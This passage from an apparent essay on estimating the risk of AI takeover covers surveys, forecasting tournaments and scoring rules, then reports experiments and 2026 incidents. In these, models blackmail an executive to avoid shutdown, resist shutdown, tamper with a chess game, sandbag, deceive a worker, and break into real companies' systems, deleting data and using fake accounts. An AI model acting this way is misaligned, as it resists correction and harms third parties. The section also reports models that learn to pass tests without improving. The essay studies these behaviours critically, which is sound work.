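In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of Grace and colleagues' three questions, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

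The close agreement among the models' answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the problem separately. Developers train language models on much of the same text, including published surveys and many arguments about p(doom), and then adjust the models' answers in similar ways. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The prompt may also have raised the figures, because it described four causes of catastrophe, including AI systems that seek power and deceive people.

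A standard formula shows how little this sort of agreement adds. Suppose that n estimates are equally noisy, and that the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging all n estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of the 241 models had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as reliable as the average of two independent models. By the same formula, if the errors of the 1,321 researchers had a correlation of just 0.1, their average would be about as reliable as that of ten independent researchers. Nobody knows the real correlation for either group, because measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer. The models' narrow spread doesn't help either, because a mistake they all share doesn't change the spread.

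Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. The more capable models may draw on better information about what AI can do, or they may have absorbed more writing by people who worry about it. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate, though it raised the top of its range. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If the models did, their answers would be somewhat more useful as evidence.

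### Can a layperson defer to the experts?

People who can't judge an argument themselves usually defer to experts. Patients trust cardiologists because cardiologists mostly agree and their patients' later health has tested their methods. Experts on AI takeover disagree and have no track record on the question. AI researchers' median estimate is 5% and their mean is 16%. The safety leaders' median is 25%, although their question wasn't limited to AI, and LeCun's estimate is close to zero. A layperson's choice of whom to defer to therefore largely determines the probability they arrive at, much as the choice of reference class did with past events.

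In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed what a novice can go on when experts disagree: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree with it, what qualifications its members have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. With AI takeover, most of these are of limited use:

- Arguments are hard for a novice to score, as Gowers found.
- Counting supporters helps only if they reached their views separately. Goldman noted that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would repeat whatever the guru said.
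- A qualification in machine learning does not cover forecasting, war or politics.
- Interests point in several directions. AI companies gain if their products seem powerful and lose if governments restrict them, while safety organisations raise money to deal with the danger. A warning counts for a little more when it costs the speaker something, as it did when Coxon resigned.

Laypeople have biases too. Gowers admits he had resisted thinking about the subject because he might discover responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. People who feel this way have a motive to believe the reassuring experts, while people who enjoy drama have a motive to believe the alarming ones.

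AI researchers deserve more deference on parts of the question than on the whole. They know more than other people about how AI systems are trained and how well they can be controlled, which bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build. But they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar disaster, which matters for his fifth premise.

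Grace and colleagues did ask about some of these parts. They described Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of the researchers who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, when asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, the median researcher gave only one, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. These answers are three years old, and wording may have influenced them too. But they concern the kind of system the respondents build and study, so a layperson has more reason to rely on them than on the respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction.

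## Forecasting tournaments and forecasters' track records

Survey respondents usually earn no more for a careful answer than for a careless one, and they rarely hear from anyone who disagrees with them. Forecasting tournaments are meant to fix both problems. Participants explain, debate and revise their forecasts, and the organisers reward those who turn out to be right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

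The most elaborate tournament on AI risk ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT was released. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk for a living.

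The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. In the final stage, each team read another team's reasoning and had a last chance to revise. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

These were the median forecasts about AI:

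| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

An AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive would not count in either row, so these figures are not estimates of the probability of takeover. The medians also don't show how widely forecasters within each group disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave practically zero.

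Months of debate changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this is puzzling if participants weighed evidence as a textbook Bayesian would. They find it less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already think, which is easier to do when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

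That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than today's systems would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones.

The written arguments don't settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI could accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* similarly criticizes published forecasts in general for giving readers a number and a few points of disagreement without a model of the world that would explain them, even though the forecasters have excellent records.

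In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, defends publishing the numbers. He says that officials who debate these risks already rely on forecasts without stating them, and that he wanted to record both groups' beliefs even though both groups might be wrong.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The organizers of a tournament held in 2022 could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones.

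The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It works a little like two friends separated in Paris who both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it. In a tournament, the truth is supposed to be the obvious meeting point. If all the other forecasters are working hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is to work hard to find it too.

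There is some evidence for the method. In forecasts of what Covid-19 policies would achieve, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that people who predict others' forecasts well tend to be accurate on short-range questions, although it is unclear whether this holds for longer-range questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reciprocal scoring depends on two assumptions that fail for AI extinction. One is that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is so little evidence to find. The other is that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other's answers than to look for the truth themselves. Since 2023, they have been able to look up the published medians instead. If a forecaster in a new tournament has good reasons to think the risk is 0.3%, or 30%, but expects everyone else to stay near the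 old expert median of 3%, reciprocal scoring rewards them for answering 3%. If the next tournament's estimates are closer together, that could be because forecasters learned something or because they copied the same number.

Using reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, perhaps because many of them spend their time among people who share their worries. This is a reason to be careful when they say that "most experts" are alarmed, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

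### What the forecasts got right and wrong by 2025

The tournament's short-term questions can be scored in the normal way. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the institute graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

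| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, since someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. It is safer to treat them as one surprise that favours the experts by a factor of two to four than to multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

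Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts and climate experts were mostly different people, but both expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

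The participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A good track record can mislead, because the "no change" rule would always predict no AI takeover and would have a perfect score until one happened.

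The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. However, the 38 questions were mostly easy, so they didn't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones very well. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so chance could easily have hidden a modest relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk.

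These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters on AI extinction more than the case for trusting experts. The case for superforecasters was that they forecast well on almost any subject, including ones they know little about. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that policymakers should ignore all the estimates, but that anyone who used them should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that domain experts do worse. In this tournament, the experts did equally well overall and better on AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% may still be closer to the truth than the experts' 3%, but their general record is no longer much of a reason to think so.

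The experts' record is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but it lends little support to their 3% estimate of the probability of extinction. Even they gave the Olympiad result only an 8.6% chance, and predicting how quickly models will learn mathematics is different from predicting whether people will lose control of them. The two groups' short-term forecasts were also too similar to explain their disagreement about extinction. The experts had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but their extinction estimates differed eightfold.

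Forecasts also tend to be less accurate over longer periods. In an earlier study of political forecasts, Tetlock found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that both groups became less accurate the further ahead they looked. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, found that experts could still beat simple base rates 25 years ahead on some questions, though they were much less accurate than over two years. But those questions were about slow changes in world politics, and the tournament's horizon was much longer, at 78 years.

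The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he has, the superforecasters in particular will have made another large error.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little. The organisers tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account.

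The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls.

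Accounts of the study quote two different pairs of medians for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. At the start, the concerned participants' median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

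A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A world ruled by AI systems where large numbers of people still lived wouldn't qualify. The 20% and the 0.12% could therefore both be well below the same people's probabilities of takeover. The two figures also don't show what experts and superforecasters in general believe, because the organisers had picked people for their disagreement.

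Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason the groups disagreed. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list much like the other side's own. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one gap. The concerned participants' own list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left this out of their version of the list, though their own case began with the claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. As with Carlsmith's premises, a person's estimate depends heavily on which list they start from.

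### Which events would change their minds?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows some of the events that would matter most to at least one group. Before considering these events, the median concerned participant's estimate for 2100 was about 25% and the median sceptic's was about 0.1%.

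| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
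| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together exactly. Some are also unstable. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if deadly incidents happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The change is large enough that such incidents go from being a bad sign to being, on balance, a good one, perhaps because they would frighten governments into acting.

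The question about copying and evading shutdown narrowed the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical sceptic at 0.2% and a typical concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the sceptic would rise to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If testers found nothing by the end of 2030, the sceptic would hardly move and the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Both consider the second result more likely, and on average they can expect the gap of about 23 percentage points to shrink by about one point.

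Sceptics can respond reasonably to evidence and still shift this little. A consistent person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The same evidence also moves people by different amounts, so two people who start far apart can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree for years. Suppose both sides accept that some finding is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A person at 25% should then go to 40%, and a person at 0.1% to 0.2%. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the finding would have to be 333 times as likely.

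However, the two groups often disagreed about what counts as evidence. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. This now looks less likely to happen, because two of the five researchers are Paul Christiano, whose estimates seem to have risen since 2023, and Nate Soares, who has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unless one of them changes direction, the other three would all have to halve their estimates to meet the condition.

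Several popular topics did not matter to the median person on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, and eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, since it might mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

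### The disagreement that remained

Both the concerned group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed far more over when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". This was the study's closest question to takeover, although some participants didn't regard such displacement as necessarily bad.

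Part of the dispute is therefore about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it afterwards. Several sceptics also said they found their own estimates worryingly high. However, nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the two groups could have reached similar numbers for different reasons.

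Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and that plans and theories usually fail in practice. They distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and thought that base rates from ordinary technology would be a poor guide to something so new. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would soon die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

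In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side relied on longer arguments because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, whereas sceptics can point out that it never has. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records, it probably isn't good enough to be an exception. An argument doesn't become more reliable because it has to be complicated. But the reply depends on the sceptics' good records, and superforecasters' record on AI now looks weaker.

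### Can a track record expose exaggerated small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record couldn't show that a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but receives almost no scoring penalty each time the event doesn't happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor use two common scoring rules in their argument. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, with a cautious one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates the smallest risks. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and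 100%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the perfect forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

But in their example the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, because one of them may happen to get questions with more surprising outcomes. If both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and the luck on those cancels out. Let ε be the cautious forecaster's minimum, here 0.01. On the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster gains an average of about ε²/4 per question, and the random variation in that gain has a standard deviation of about ε/2. After N questions, the expected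 lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead has to be about 1.645 times its standard deviation, which gives

N ≈ 11/ε²

With ε = 0.01, that is about 110,000 questions. The same correction lowers the Brier figure from a trillion to roughly 100,000.

No one will answer 100,000 tournament questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for ordinary tournaments. But only about 1,000 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if none happened, that would count against the forecaster at the usual 5% significance level. The same test would take about 100 questions for a forecaster who says 3%, like the median AI expert, and about 790 for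 one who says 0.38%, like the median superforecaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules encourage higher estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says one in a million instead of 1% gains about 0.01 on each question where the event doesn't occur and loses about 9.2 if it does, so a single event would cancel the gains from about 900 questions without one. They infer that an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range. But the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a note. As with Bates's survey, a decision-maker needs the mean, even though it may look exaggerated next to a typical value.

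Forecasts of AI takeover can't be tested on 300 separate questions, because there is only one humanity and the forecasts for 2100 all concern the same century. Someone could try to create more questions by asking, for each of 300 new models, whether it will take over within a year of its release. These questions would not be independent, because a few companies make most of the leading models, using similar methods. Suppose there is a 1% chance that those methods share a hidden flaw that would make all 300 models take over, and that otherwise none of them will. A forecaster who says 1% for every model is then exactly right, yet there is a 99% chance that no model takes over. Seeing no takeovers would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the 1% was too high.

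Forecasters could more easily build a track record on unrelated rare events, such as dam failures, coups and large earthquakes. If someone had given hundreds of these events a 1% chance and none had happened, we would have good reason to lower their estimate for AI too. A record of accurate forecasts would be less informative, because a person can judge earthquakes and coups well and still overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI.

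## Experiments, incidents and developers' risk reports

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real AI systems before becoming much more worried. Researchers have since observed a good deal of it, first in staged experiments and then, in 2026, in tests that accidentally reached real companies. These observations can show what current models do under particular conditions. To estimate the probability of takeover from them, a forecaster also has to judge how often those conditions arise and whether far more capable systems would behave the same way.

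### Blackmail and cheating at chess

In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models control of a fictional company's email account. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to threaten him, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

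In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. In a 2026 follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other failures in simulations, in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

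Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The models could win by tampering with the record of the game. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to change the board position in 74% of games and DeepSeek-R1 in 8%.

DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved in 79% of runs in one experiment and 8% in the other. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments tested different kinds of misconduct. But neither figure is a general rate of misbehavior, since each depends on the situation the researchers built as well as on the model.

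### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They criticise research on "scheming" (pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically) by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird", which her trainers took as a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated a request for an orange.

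Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In an often-repeated story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website because the model couldn't. Collections of striking cases are also anecdotal. In the summer of 2025, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions. The winning submissions show that such behaviour exists, but a contest for the best examples can't measure how common it is.

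Many studies also lack a proper control condition. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as an obedient model would. In another, some models working through maths problems overwrote a shutdown command despite an instruction to let themselves be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may also waver between the two, and nobody would treat that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

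They object that the researchers who ran the blackmail experiment wrote a story that closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a violent gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show. They also note that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expect very powerful AI soon. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously, and they do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

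This criticism is strong against anyone who reads the 96% as a forecast of how office assistants will behave. It is weaker against the claim that models are capable of such behaviour, because one clear case is enough to refute a claim that safety training has made blackmail impossible. Some of the researchers claimed only that models are capable of it. One group, whose insider-trading experiment Summerfield and colleagues quote, called its result an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues also accept the chess result for o3, though they object that the study's definition of hacking could include merely bad moves.

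The actor comparison is also limited, because an actor's gun is a prop, while an AI agent playing a criminal may have a working email account and access to a company's servers. It could do the same harm with them as an agent that wasn't playing a role. Role-play still matters for predicting how often a model will misbehave, because a model that misbehaves only when a story calls for it will do so less often than one that misbehaves whenever it would gain something.

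### Four break-ins during security tests

Some evidence from 2026 comes from unplanned incidents. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to get into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during these exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

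- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
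- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had kept writing in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated, and Anthropic took this at face value. It changed its mind after running experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the network was real, the model wrote more about possible harm but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to treat the outputs as signs of a real system.

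Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on, and they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The research model seemed better behaved because it had stopped, but it usually continued the attack when staff reran the episode. Opus 4.7 had correctly written that its target was a real company, but assumed that the attack was allowed. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

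These experiments are close to what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, because they change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Summerfield and colleagues had also warned against the mistake made in July, which was to treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of what it "believes". They mainly feared that researchers would make models look more sinister than they are, but in this case the written reasoning had made the model look more innocent.

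Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. This is evidence against the most alarming reading of the incidents. But a model that treats its actions as part of an authorised exercise has little reason to hide them, so the cases don't show what a model would do if it had something to hide. Also, when staff questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

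The finding also covers only those four cases. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Using fake accounts is a form of deception, even if the model didn't hide its actions from the testers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside AI models at Anthropic, lists attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AI systems.

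Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for such behaviour and found only the four incidents, which took place over seven runs, but most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anyone. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the British test, in which the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Nobody has a figure for the rate per real opportunity in ordinary use, which would matter most. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because few users tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

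### Which step towards takeover do the incidents support?

The incidents bear most directly on the third of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems are much harder to build. Anthropic tested these models before release, but its tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Mythos 5 was useful enough to release and had a serious flaw that Anthropic had missed. That should raise estimates of how easily such flaws go unnoticed before release, at least at a company under pressure to release models quickly.

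Mythos 5 even showed a small amount of power-seeking in the theoretical sense. It tried to gain money and access because they were useful for something else, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It needed an email account to publish its package and a phone number to register the account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. None of this was part of the exercise.

But it sought them for a narrow purpose, and nothing in the four cases suggests that a model tried to keep resources or escape human control once the exercise was over. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. They caused nothing like the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. His fifth requires AI systems to go on gaining power while people try to stop them, but in these cases the model either continued to the end of its exercise or stopped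 early. The incidents also show that people can learn from failures they survive. Anthropic notified the victims, published the Mythos 5 transcript, tightened its testing and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

Pessimists can fairly argue that a far more capable system could do enormous damage by recklessly ignoring signs of harm while pursuing a large task, even if it had no desire for power. A takeover, however, requires the system to overcome sustained resistance, and a model that stops its attack when it gets clear evidence that its target is real is still some way from that.

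### How far does better training carry over?

Other experiments suggest that developers can train much of this behaviour away. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues used fictional dilemmas similar to the blackmail one to test how well the effects of safety training carry over to situations that the training didn't include. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one of the tests fell to about zero, even though advising a person is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

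When Kutasov and colleagues, in the same work, trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not. The models had in effect learned to pass the test. Someone who saw only the test scores could not have told this training from training that also improved the audit results.

Automated methods may also help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the gains held on a test that the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems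 already had public tests that the agents could use to check whether a method was working. No such test exists for a misaligned aim that a model reveals only when it could succeed.

Lindsey's overall judgment in December 2026 was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carried over and some didn't. Together these findings suggest that training can instil some good behaviour, but that a good test score isn't enough to show that it has.

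Newer models' test results could overstate or understate the danger. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training caused the drop. The newer models took the harmful action only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The 30% might therefore overstate the danger, because a model that correctly recognises a simulation harms no one by attacking it. But the improvement might be partly illusory if newer models are better at noticing tests and behave well because of it. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better in the British tests because of better training or because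 they knew they were being tested.

### Why shared evidence need not bring agreement

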